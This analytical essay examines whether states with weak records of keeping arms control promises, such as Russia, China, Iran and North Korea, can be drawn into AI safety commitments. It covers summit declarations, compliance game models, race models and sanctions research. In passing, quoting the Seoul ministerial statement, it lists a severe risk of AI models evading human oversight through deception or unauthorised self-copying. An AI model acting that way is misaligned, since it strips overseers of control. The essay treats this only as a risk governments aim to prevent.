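# Isolation or Engagement: Bringing States with Weak Compliance Records into AI Safety Commitments

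## Which states have weak records, and what they have signed on AI

An AI safety commitment is a promise by a state, binding or not, that aims to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Governments have been making such promises since 2023, mostly at a series of international summits. A state's compliance record is its history of keeping, breaking, leaving or never joining international commitments. Several of the states whose promises on AI would matter most have weak records. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have all been accused of having weak records on nuclear weapons, and different critics have accused the United States of the same.

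Suppose a government with a weak record can build a dangerous AI system, or misuse one that somebody else built. Other governments can admit it to their agreements, knowing it may not keep its promise. They can press it with penalties or offers. Or they can exclude it and make rules among themselves, which leaves the dangerous system outside those rules. Diplomats usually call the last option isolation and the first two engagement.

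People have argued over the same choice in arms control for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties for the US Congress, reports that some believe agreements do little to restrain America's adversaries but restrain American forces too much. Many others value agreements because they make rival forces more transparent, ease military planning and limit weapons. People disagree partly because they group together states that have failed to keep their promises in quite different ways.

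### Five kinds of weak record

Some states sign agreements and then violate them in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and went on running a large weapons programme. The other parties keep complying because they do not know about the violation, and penalties cannot help until someone discovers it. The remedy is detection by inspectors with a right to go where they choose, intelligence services, or defectors.

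A disputed violation is harder to handle, because the charge is public but the parties cannot agree whether it is true. The best-known example is the dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles, and the inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile of a banned range. Russia denied it, then later acknowledged a missile called the 9M729 but said its range was just under 500 kilometres. Russia also made its own charges, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

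By then neither side had the right to inspect, and meetings of the treaty's commission settled nothing. In January 2019 Russian officers showed the missile's canister to foreign attachés and journalists. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody can determine a missile's range from a static display. The NATO allies backed the American finding. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, and within weeks it tested a ground-launched cruise missile from the same type of launcher that Moscow had complained about.

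The parties had no agreed way to establish the facts, such as a standing right to examine a suspect missile or a neutral body whose findings both would accept. Heavier penalties would probably have added little while each government claimed to be the wronged party. This assumes that the two really disagreed about the facts. If Moscow wanted the missile and knew that it broke the treaty, as Washington held, then Moscow cheated in secret and was found out, and better procedures would only have shortened the dispute.

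Other members need no investigation to know that a state has openly withdrawn from a treaty. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members forgo nuclear weapons, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006. The treaty's members had done too little to deter withdrawal. A treaty can discourage states from leaving by requiring long notice periods, by making them return equipment they obtained as members, or by providing continuing benefits that stop on exit.

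Other states intend to comply but can't. Russia and the United States both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Such states need money, engineers and time, and the United States paid for part of Russia's work. Economic penalties would take away resources they need to comply.

India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the NPT, so other states cannot accuse them of breaching it or invoke its clauses against them. Other states can only change the terms or make staying out less attractive. For decades, most exporters of nuclear technology refused to sell to India. In 2008 they lifted that ban in return for inspections of its civilian reactors, without requiring it to join the treaty.

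One state can fall into several of these categories. Russia inherited the Soviet record of secret cheating on biological weapons, was in a dispute over the INF Treaty, and was late destroying its chemical weapons because it lacked money. A single trustworthiness grade would hide that one of these failures called for penalties and another for help.

### The dispute over whose record is bad

No neutral body rates how well states comply with their agreements. The most systematic public account comes from an interested party, the US government, which judges its own compliance and that of other states every year. The U.S. Department of State (2024) explained that it prepares this report with the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence and relies on evidence from American intelligence agencies. The next edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and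 Disarmament Agreements* (U.S. Department of State, 2025), covers the United States first and then other states, including North Korea. The report's judgments about US rivals may well be right, but much of the evidence is secret, and outsiders cannot check it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, a response to the 2020 edition, made that complaint and also argued that Washington was blaming others on little evidence while dismantling its own commitments. The United States had withdrawn from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, and had said it was unlikely to extend New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. France, Germany and several other European governments also publicly regretted the Open Skies decision, although they shared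 American concerns about how Russia was carrying out the treaty. They had made a similar protest in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran.

Whether Russia has complied with New START depends on which obligation one examines. The treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each to deploy up to 1,550 warheads and to inspect the other's bases at short notice. Inspections stopped with the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation on 21 February 2023. According to Radio Svoboda's *Рубио* (2026), Vladimir Putin gave Western arms deliveries to Ukraine as the reason and insisted on counting the arsenals of America's NATO allies as well, while the Russian foreign ministry promised to keep to the numerical limits and to continue exchanging notices of missile launches. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* summarises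 a report in which American officials found that Russia was refusing inspections and withholding data, so they could no longer verify the warhead limit. Russia may have kept the cap while breaking the duties that would have let anyone confirm it, which makes the cap much less useful to the United States.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said at the time that Russia had stopped complying in 2023 after violating the treaty for years. His department had not formally found Russia in breach until January 2023.

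The case against China is weaker. Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026) reports that, in the days around the expiry, the American under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling, a method that weakens an explosion's seismic signal. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that monitors the world for nuclear tests, replied that it had identified no event matching a nuclear test on that date, and that later analyses had not changed this. His answer does not clear China, since decoupling is meant to make tests hard to detect, but the accusation rests on evidence that DiNanno did not publish. Even a proven test would not have broken a treaty in force, because the test-ban treaty, which China and the United States have signed but not ratified, has never taken effect.

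Doubts about Washington have recently spread from treaties to technology. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported acute concern in Europe about relying on American AI after President Trump's efforts to acquire Greenland. In the same article, Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, argued that every government needs to be able to turn its AI systems on and off itself. This worry is more about relying on a supplier than about broken promises, but a government that holds it will still hesitate to accept an AI agreement that Washington polices.

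Hostility and a poor compliance record are different things, though politicians often conflate them. Relations between Russia and the United States collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, yet for years afterwards American officials continued to find Russia in compliance with New START's central limits. South Korea, a close American ally, admitted in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a small quantity of uranium without declaring it to international inspectors. Hostility helps predict what a government might like to do with a dangerous technology, but whether a promise would restrain it is a separate question. A hostile government may keep a promise if it gains from the other side's restraint, so governments that exclude a state for its hostility alone may lose a commitment that it would have kept.

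### What states have signed on AI

Governments have met at four AI summits since November 2023, and the American and Chinese presidents made a separate statement in November 2024. The table also includes the leaders' declaration from Seoul, which is distinct from the longer ministerial statement issued the next day. The third column lists which of the five states with the most disputed records endorsed each text.

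| Text | Endorsers | Of the United States, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Anything others could catch a state breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | United States, China | No |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | United States | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | United States | Nearly: a plan to draft proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
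| US-China statement, Lima, November 2024 | The two presidents | United States, China | In principle: letting AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons; no means of checking |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries at the first count; 61 signatories on a later list | China | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | United States, China, Russia, Iran | No |

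Published counts of signatories to the New Delhi declaration range from 86 to 91, depending on the date and on whether organisations are included. On the day of release, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gave 86 countries and two international organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, which together match the 88 in the first official announcement. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported. The Indian government's magazine also gives 91, in New India Samachar's *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). A copy of the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) on an Indian embassy's website lists 89 names, including Bangladesh but not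 Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it seems to date from between the two counts. Russia and Iran were among the original signatories, and ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026) named both from the first official release. The embassy's list also includes Cuba and Myanmar, but not North Korea.

Others can catch a state breaking a promise only if the state promised to do or avoid a specific act and there is some way to check whether it complied. Almost nothing in the table commits a state to a specific act.

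In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but their commitments were mild. They resolved to intensify their cooperation, support a network of safety research and build policies on risk, "collaborating as appropriate while recognising our approaches may differ". The only item with a date was that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, which they did. A signatory could have trained a system recklessly without breaking any of these commitments.

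The ministers at Seoul came closest to a definite commitment. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes severe risks in some detail, including a model that gives meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or one that evades human oversight by deception or by copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported this as a commitment to shared thresholds, which overstates the text. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, but no government could be shown to have defaulted, because the ministers had stated only an ambition and had not made any particular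 government responsible for a draft. China, which had signed at Bletchley, was not a party to the Seoul ministerial statement.

The same ministers also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the chemical and biological weapons conventions and with a UN Security Council resolution on keeping such weapons from non-state groups. A state that violated these would be breaking law that predates the Seoul statement, which added no new duties or inspectors.

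In Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took up a much clearer rule. They affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) gives the same substance and specifies human control "instead of AI". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. A government would breach the rule by handing the launch decision to a machine. But affirming a need is weaker than promising to meet it, and the presidents set up no means of checking. Any breach would be in the command software of a nuclear force, which either government would be very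 unlikely to open to foreign inspectors.

The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that the Paris signatories called for a global dialogue on governance and urged against market concentration. The United States and Britain did not sign. The New Delhi declaration had more signatories, but almost all the content on safety was gone. Its endorsers "take note of" a charter, a set of guiding principles and several platforms, most of them labelled voluntary, and the text never uses the words "safety" or "risk", so it is barely an AI safety commitment. The Russian and Iranian signatures show that both governments will join a large declaration when it requires nothing of them, but are no evidence that either would accept a limit.

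Four summits are too few to show that each distrusted state that joins dilutes the text. China was at Bletchley, where the language on risk was strong. The country whose position had changed most by 2026 was the United States. According to Nolan, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, used his speech in New Delhi to reject centralised oversight of AI. India's development agenda as host and the change of government in the United States explain the thin text at least as well as the presence of Russia and Iran.

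Leading AI developers signed slightly firmer commitments in New Delhi, agreeing to publish anonymised, aggregate findings on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages. Outsiders can check whether a company has published its findings, but neither commitment limits what a state may build. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told Nolan that attendees had talked widely in the corridors about risks from child safety to loss of control, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was glad there were any commitments at all and hoped governments would later make binding agreements with each other.

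### How far evidence from other fields carries over

Nobody can yet measure how well distrusted states keep AI safety commitments, because governments have made almost none whose violation others could detect. Evidence on what works has to come from arms control, environmental treaties, finance and cyber security, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest when it comes to checking compliance. The New START parties could count warheads and missiles on a base. A trained AI model is a file that an engineer can copy to another country in an afternoon, and the chips that trained it may be running hospital software the next day. There is also no agreed unit for limiting AI. New START set a limit of 1,550 warheads, while the Seoul ministers were still hoping for proposals on where a threshold might lie, and the Bletchley signatories conceded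 that the capabilities in question "are not fully understood". In 2026, DiNanno argued that New START's 2010 limits were no longer relevant with China building up its arsenal. A limit on AI capabilities would probably become outdated much sooner.

Private companies build most of the leading AI models, whereas governments own their missiles. A state that promises safe AI is therefore largely promising to control its companies, and it can fail because its regulators are weak, even if it never intended to cheat. In this respect AI resembles banking or the chemical industry more than it does missiles, so the record of environmental and financial agreements may be the better guide. But the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan, which makes the politics between them much like those between two rival nuclear powers.

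Lessons about how governments react to penalties, exclusion or payment should apply to AI better than lessons about detection. A ruler facing sanctions considers what he would lose, who else will trade with him and how retreat would look at home, and these concerns are much the same whether the dispute is over centrifuges or data centres. But the stakes may differ. A government that expects advanced AI to decide its economic and military standing will endure heavier penalties to keep it than most governments would have endured to keep an ozone-destroying refrigerant, so a penalty that was enough for refrigerants could easily be too small for AI.

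## When a distrusted state will keep its promise

A government that has signed a limit on AI training but feels no duty to honour it will keep the limit only as long as it gains more by complying than by cheating. Political scientists usually study this choice as a repeated game, a model in which players face the same decision many times and can react to what happened before. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is one such game, and it has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s, according to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai. In a single round, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but if both cheat, both end up worse off than if both had complied. Repetition can make cooperation possible because a side that cheats may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds.

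### The compliance condition

The model considers one state and assumes that everyone else reacts automatically. In each period, say a year, the state gets a payoff of c if it complies and t if it cheats. Others have a chance q of detecting the cheating in any given year. If they do, they end cooperation for good, and the state gets only p per year from the next year on. Cheating brings the state more that year than complying does, and the payoff after cooperation ends is the lowest, so t > c > p. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, is the value the state puts on a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now.

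A state that always complies gets c every year, which is worth c/(1 − δ) in total. Now let it cheat for one year and then go back to complying. It gets t at once. From the next year on it gets p for ever with probability q, and c for ever with probability 1 − q. Complying is at least as good when

c/(1 − δ) ≥ t + δ[qp + (1 − q)c]/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

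δq(c − p) ≥ (1 − δ)(t − c).

The left side is the expected loss from getting caught, and the right side is the gain from cheating. The factor 1 − δ scales down the gain because it lasts one year, while the punishment lasts forever. A state that plans to cheat every year until someone notices faces the same condition.

With δ = 0.9, c = 3, t = 5 and p = 1, the right side is 0.2 and the left side is 1.8q, so q must be at least 0.11. Inspectors could therefore deter a violation even if they would miss it in eight years out of nine. But if the state cheated anyway, it would go undetected for nine years on average, which is too long if the violation is a dangerous AI system.

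Changing one value at a time moves the required detection rate a long way:

| Case | c | t | p | Lowest yearly chance of detection that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Outside partners soften the punishment | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| Compliance brings extra benefits | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Cheating brings a lasting lead in AI | 3 | 20 | 1 | 0.94 |
| The state is already fully punished | 1 | 5 | 1 | None is enough |

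Each method of dealing with a distrusted state changes one of these terms. Sanctions lower p, membership and payments raise c, and verification raises q. Rival coalitions raise p again by giving a punished state somewhere else to trade, borrow or buy chips.

Sanctions deter a state only if it can avoid them by complying. If p falls from 1 to 0, the required detection rate drops from 0.11 to 0.07. But sanctions that stay in place whatever the state does lower c along with p, and once the two are equal, the state is no worse off being caught than complying. Even perfect inspection can't deter it then unless someone first offers it something, even if only to lift some of the sanctions.

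The figure of 0.04 for benefits is too low in many real cases because it assumes that the extra benefit reaches only states that comply. A state that cheats secretly would normally keep collecting its membership privileges or payments until someone caught it, so t would also rise from 5 to 6. The required rate is then 0.07, the same as for a sanction of equal size.

The row for the AI lead is the most worrying. If t rises above 21, no detection rate is enough, because a single year of cheating is worth more than everything the state could lose later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)*, a study of controls built into AI chips, describes a similar problem, in which agreements that rely on verification alone would become unstable and dangerous if key states believed that a sudden defection could be decisive. With nearly instant checks, though,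 the cheater might have to finish the decisive act within hours. Fast detection shrinks t because it gives the cheater less time to profit.

Whether a state keeps its promise also depends on how patient it is. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language (2026)* shows that in any repeated contract where detection is certain, both parties can rationally comply if their patience (δ) is above some threshold. That threshold is 0.5 in the base case and 0.9 when the probability of detection is 0.11. A ruler who expects to lose office soon, or who thinks the AI race will be over in three years, may be well below the threshold.

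The condition does not include a state's past conduct or its friendliness. A record of broken promises is useful as evidence about the values in the condition. It may suggest, for example, that a government is impatient or can easily avoid punishment. The record itself can also make compliance less likely if other states respond by withholding the benefits that would have made compliance worthwhile.

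### What the model leaves out

Inspectors make mistakes, so suppose that each year there is a chance f that others wrongly punish a state that has complied. Compliance is then worth less to the state, because it may be punished anyway, and the condition becomes δ(q − f)(c − p) ≥ (1 − δ + δf)(t − c). With f at only 0.05, the required detection rate in the base case nearly doubles, from 0.11 to 0.21.

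Mistrust of the punisher has the same effect, because the state acts on its own estimate of f, the chance of unfair punishment. After the American accusation of a secret nuclear test, Beijing may well put f above zero. To deter such a state, a punisher has to persuade it that compliance will be safe, which heavier threats don't do.

Governments may also be unwilling to carry out the punishment. In the model, cooperation ends automatically, but real governments have to choose to end it, and doing so often harms them too. A state that expects them to back down will act on a higher p than the one they have announced.

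Treating the state as a single rational actor also leaves out its domestic politics. A government may break a trade agreement to please an industry at home even if the country loses overall. Some scholars link compliance to the type of regime, and Simmons, reviewing this literature, reports that their explanations often rest on liberal principles and beliefs. The evidence that democracies keep their commitments better is disputed. Verification has political drawbacks too, since inspectors may learn military secrets, and a state that fears this will value the agreement less.

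The values can also change while an agreement is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause AI development, one of them six months behind the other. If the laggard secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. In the model, a 32% chance of detection in that time is enough to deter it, even though an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years a secret programme would catch up in less than six months. As the catch-up time shrinks, deterrence takes more intensive monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause.

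If two countries are equally capable and any lead at all is decisive, no finite amount of monitoring deters cheating. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the 19-month figure is not a forecast. The more robust finding is that an AI agreement may deter cheating when it is signed and later stop doing so, even if neither side's intentions change.

### Whether states break promises on purpose

All of this assumes that a state that breaks a promise has chosen to. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that this is seldom true, and thought that scholars who looked only at states' calculations of interest missed most of what goes wrong with treaties.

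They didn't claim to have measured how often states comply, and doubted that anyone could. As an example, they asked how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They proposed as a working assumption that states generally tend to comply, and gave three reasons. Officials have too little time to reassess every obligation, so they follow the existing rule. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests. And most officials feel bound by law. They also cited a survey of two centuries of American foreign policy by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply.

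Chayes and Chayes attribute most apparent breaches to unclear treaty language, a lack of money or expertise, or the time that large social and economic changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't produce the figures without help. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial aid, and more openness. They preferred persistent argument to punishment except in flagrant cases.

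Chayes and Chayes's best example of a flagrant violation is a radar station that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. This one was 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The United States objected for years without leaving the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the station. Chayes and Chayes took this as a success for persuasion. But the United States had also made further arms control agreements depend on the outcome, so the Soviet Union stood to lose them by refusing.

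Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance is generally good but argued that this proves little. A school orchestra that has cut its rehearsals, they pointed out, may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. Similarly, governments avoid treaties they expect states to break, so most of the treaties they sign require little.

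They called the missing quantity the depth of cooperation, or how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it. Greater depth widens the gap between t and c. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and value next year's payoff at 0.95 of this year's. A treaty cutting tariffs by 5% holds if a violation brings two periods of punishment. Even if punishment lasts forever, the deepest cut that holds is about 37%.

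Their historical evidence is suggestive, though they chose the cases as counterexamples and not as a sample. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty, signed in 1979, let the two superpowers' nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty, signed after the First World War, was much more ambitious, and its parties cheated on it. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% over its announced size, and two American aircraft carriers were also over the limit, by margins too large for ambiguity to explain. Domestic politics then held the United States back from responding even to violations that officials knew about or suspected.

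The two camps explain compliance with oil pollution treaties differently. For more than twenty years, treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers far exceeded the limits. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost complete. Chayes and Chayes attributed this to the new rule being easy for port officials to check. Downs and colleagues pointed out that ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Detection and punishment improved together, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

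The weak point in Downs and colleagues' argument is that nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. They conceded that the INF Treaty and the strategic arms cuts that followed look deep and had little enforcement, and suggested that the collapse of the Soviet system explains them. That explanation fits the later cuts better than the INF Treaty, which was signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Even so, they are right in their central warning that a good record of keeping easy promises is poor evidence that states will keep hard ones, especially since states tend to join agreements they would have obeyed anyway.

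The two views conflict less than they seem to. The compliance condition doesn't apply to a state that can't comply. If a state could comply but would gain a great deal by cheating, aid and clearer wording won't persuade it to comply. Much of the disagreement is about how many states fall into each group.

### Which AI commitments need enforcement

Most of what governments have promised on AI fits the management view of Chayes and Chayes. Even with the thresholds that the Seoul ministers planned, two governments could honestly disagree about whether a model gives terrorists meaningful help. A procedure for settling the question would help more than a penalty. When a state's regulators are too weak to keep its promise, training and money would help, even if others distrust the state.

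Limits on the most capable systems fit the enforcement view, because a cap on the computing power used for training or a pause in development would require governments to give up something they would otherwise pursue hard.

The Lima statement on human control over nuclear weapons falls somewhere between these. Washington and Beijing probably both want human control anyway, so the temptation to break the rule is usually small and little enforcement may be needed. That temptation could grow quickly if either came to fear an attack too fast for its commanders to respond to.

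Chayes and Chayes would say that shallow promises can deepen. The ozone treaty of 1985 required only cooperation in research and policy. Two years later the parties agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and by 1990 they had agreed to end it. The promises made at AI summits have so far become shallower.

### Rewards and penalties in an AI race

The compliance condition assumes there is always a next year. A race may end when somebody wins, which removes the future consequences that were supposed to keep the players compliant. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models this case.

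Two developers race over many rounds, 100 on average in the main example. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. Both earn a small income each round, and the first to finish wins a very large prize. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The researchers then simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

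When skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

- Above about 78%, developers choose safety without any incentive.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off safe, yet they end up racing unsafely.
- Below 33%, speed is better for the group as well as for each developer.

Only the middle range has a problem that incentives could fix. The results depended on speed. The usual remedy in repeated games, starting safe and then copying the other player's last move, made no difference. Neither did fining unsafe developers a round's income, because that income is tiny compared with the prize.

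Han and colleagues therefore let safe developers slow down an unsafe rival, or speed up a safe one, by giving up some of their own speed. In the middle range, penalties reduced unsafe development even when the punisher slowed itself as much as its rival. Rewards helped only if they sped up the recipient by more than they slowed the giver. They beat penalties only when they slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient by far more. Rewarders also stayed rare, since a safe developer could accept help without giving any.

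When risk was low, highly efficient penalties suppressed fast development that would have benefited everyone, while rewards did not. The researchers concluded that rewards are the safer choice while the level of risk is unknown, and that penalties may work better once it is clearly high. This is an argument for starting with rewards when governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, though a weak one if waiting to learn the risk could itself be disastrous.

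The model differs greatly from relations between states. Developers that use the same strategy move at the same speed, so it can't represent a rich power facing a poor one, and they choose only between full precautions and none. The paper acknowledges both limits. It also leaves out accidental lapses that could set off long retaliation. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, whereas the AI harms that worry governments most would reach people in other countries. If the model included harm to others, the range in which private gain conflicts with the common good would probably be wider.

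The model's most generous assumption is that a punisher can see after each round whether the other side took precautions, and can respond in the next one. A distrusted state would try to hide that information, and a government that can't tell safe work from unsafe work may end up speeding up an unsafe rival.

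## Sanctions and threats of sanctions

Sanctions are economic or diplomatic penalties that one government, the sender, imposes or threatens to change the conduct of another, the target. In the compliance condition, they lower p, the yearly payoff of a state caught cheating. Real sanctions often fail to meet one of the assumptions behind that calculation: that the penalty will be imposed, that it will hurt the people who make the decisions, and that it will end once the state complies.

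### From threat to relief

A sender first states its demand and the penalty for refusing. If the target refuses, the sender cuts trade, aid or finance, and the target loses income. The target gives in if it minds the loss more than the concession, and the sender then lifts the penalty.

Many sanctions cost the target too little. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) estimated that successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of national income and failed ones 1.6%, excluding the UN embargo on Iraq, which was far more costly than any other. When the sender wanted a major policy change, the figures were 5.5% and 0.7%. The researchers advised senders to impose the full penalty at once, because a slow build-up gives the target time to find other suppliers and rally its public. Failed sanctions lasted nearly twice as long as successful ones, but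 this was partly because senders dislike admitting failure and so keep failed sanctions in place.

Even the measures against Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine had a modest effect on trade. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, found that Russia's trade with the countries imposing sanctions fell by about 24% relative to its trade with other countries. American and Canadian sanctions reduced trade the most, and British and Japanese sanctions the least. Trade with China, India and Turkey became cheaper, possibly by enough to leave Russia better off overall. Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From imposition to lifting*, estimated that a complete ban has a larger effect, cutting trade between the two countries by about 58%, and argued that older methods understate the damage by nearly half.

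Sanctions may also seriously harm people with no say in the decision. Pape (1997) pointed out in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* that rulers can often protect themselves and their supporters by shifting the burden onto opponents or groups without political rights. By his account, Nigeria's blockade of the breakaway region of Biafra in the late 1960s starved two million people but had little effect on the outcome, which Nigerian troops decided. He added that nationalism makes even weak states willing to suffer rather than obey foreigners. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 47% of cases against democracies and 28% against autocracies, although the effect of regime type was less clear once they controlled for other factors.

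Governments that impose sanctions also have trouble enforcing them. Most sanctions in recent years have come from individual governments rather than the UN, and Sabatini and Isard (2025) describe how hard it is for officials and companies to coordinate the overlapping rules of different jurisdictions. When there is a gap between two sets of rules, the target can legally avoid both.

The last step, relief, fails when the target doesn't believe that the sender will lift the penalty. The law firm Steptoe judged in its July 2026 *Sanctions Update* that Iran did not trust Washington to deliver promised relief, or even to release cash. One cause is that American presidents find it tempting to abandon commitments made by a predecessor from the other party, as a contributor noted in a scholarly roundtable at ISSF, a forum on international security. Senders in general also rarely lift sanctions. Yalcin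 and colleagues found that very few ended between 2021 and 2023, while the number in force grew by more than a fifth every year.

A target that expects no relief has no reason to concede. The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2019) proposed several remedies for this problem in disputes over nuclear weapons. Governments could back trade with the target through export credits and guarantees, and state clearly which business is legal after a deal. They could also give the nuclear issue priority over other disputes, which might mean lifting sanctions imposed for unrelated reasons. Lifting sanctions does seem to bring economic benefits. Kwon and colleagues found that trade recovers surprisingly quickly on average once sanctions end, so a target that believed the promise of relief would have a reason to concede.

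### How often sanctions succeed

Estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from about 4% to 56%, mostly because researchers differ on what counts as a case and what counts as success.

Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 episodes that began between 1914 and 2000. Some involved several targets or goals, which gave them 204 results to score. They rated each result on two scales from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two ratings and counted any product of 9 or more as a success. By that standard, 70 of the 204 succeeded, or 34%. They acknowledge that this is a low bar, since a score of 9 means that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal the sender partly achieved.

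Success depended heavily on the demand. Sanctions with modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded 51% of the time, while those meant to weaken a rival's armed forces or force some other major change succeeded about 30% of the time. Sanctions also succeeded more often between governments that had been on friendly terms beforehand (46%) than between hostile ones (19%). Seven of the nine successes against hostile states also involved military force or the threat of it. A demand that a rival limit its most advanced AI would be a major demand on a hostile state, so the overall success rate of 34% is too optimistic for this case.

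Pape went back to an earlier edition of the same study, which covered 115 cases and claimed success in 40. He accepted a success only if the target gave up a significant part of what the sender wanted, the sanctions or the threat came first, and nothing else explained the change better. Only five cases passed, about 4% of the total. Of the other 35:

- Force or a foreign-backed coup decided 18.
- In 8 the target made no real concession.
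- Another 6 were trade disputes, which he thought should be kept apart from political ones.
- In 3 he could not separate the effect of sanctions from other causes.

Some of Pape's corrections are hard to dispute. The earlier edition credited economic sanctions with making Greece back down in 1925, but the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and threatened a show of naval force instead. His correction on Rhodesia is more debatable. He argued that a decade of sanctions had hardly affected its economy, and that white rule ended because guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese arms. One could reply that a sanctioned government has less money to fight guerrillas, but Pape classed that effect as economic warfare and did not count it.

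Pape's recount could only lower the figure, because he re-examined the claimed successes but not the claimed failures. The denominator matters less, since dropping the 27 cases he attributed to force, trade disputes or unclear causes raises his rate only to about 6%. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the researchers he criticised, disputed his findings, and Pape defended them in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

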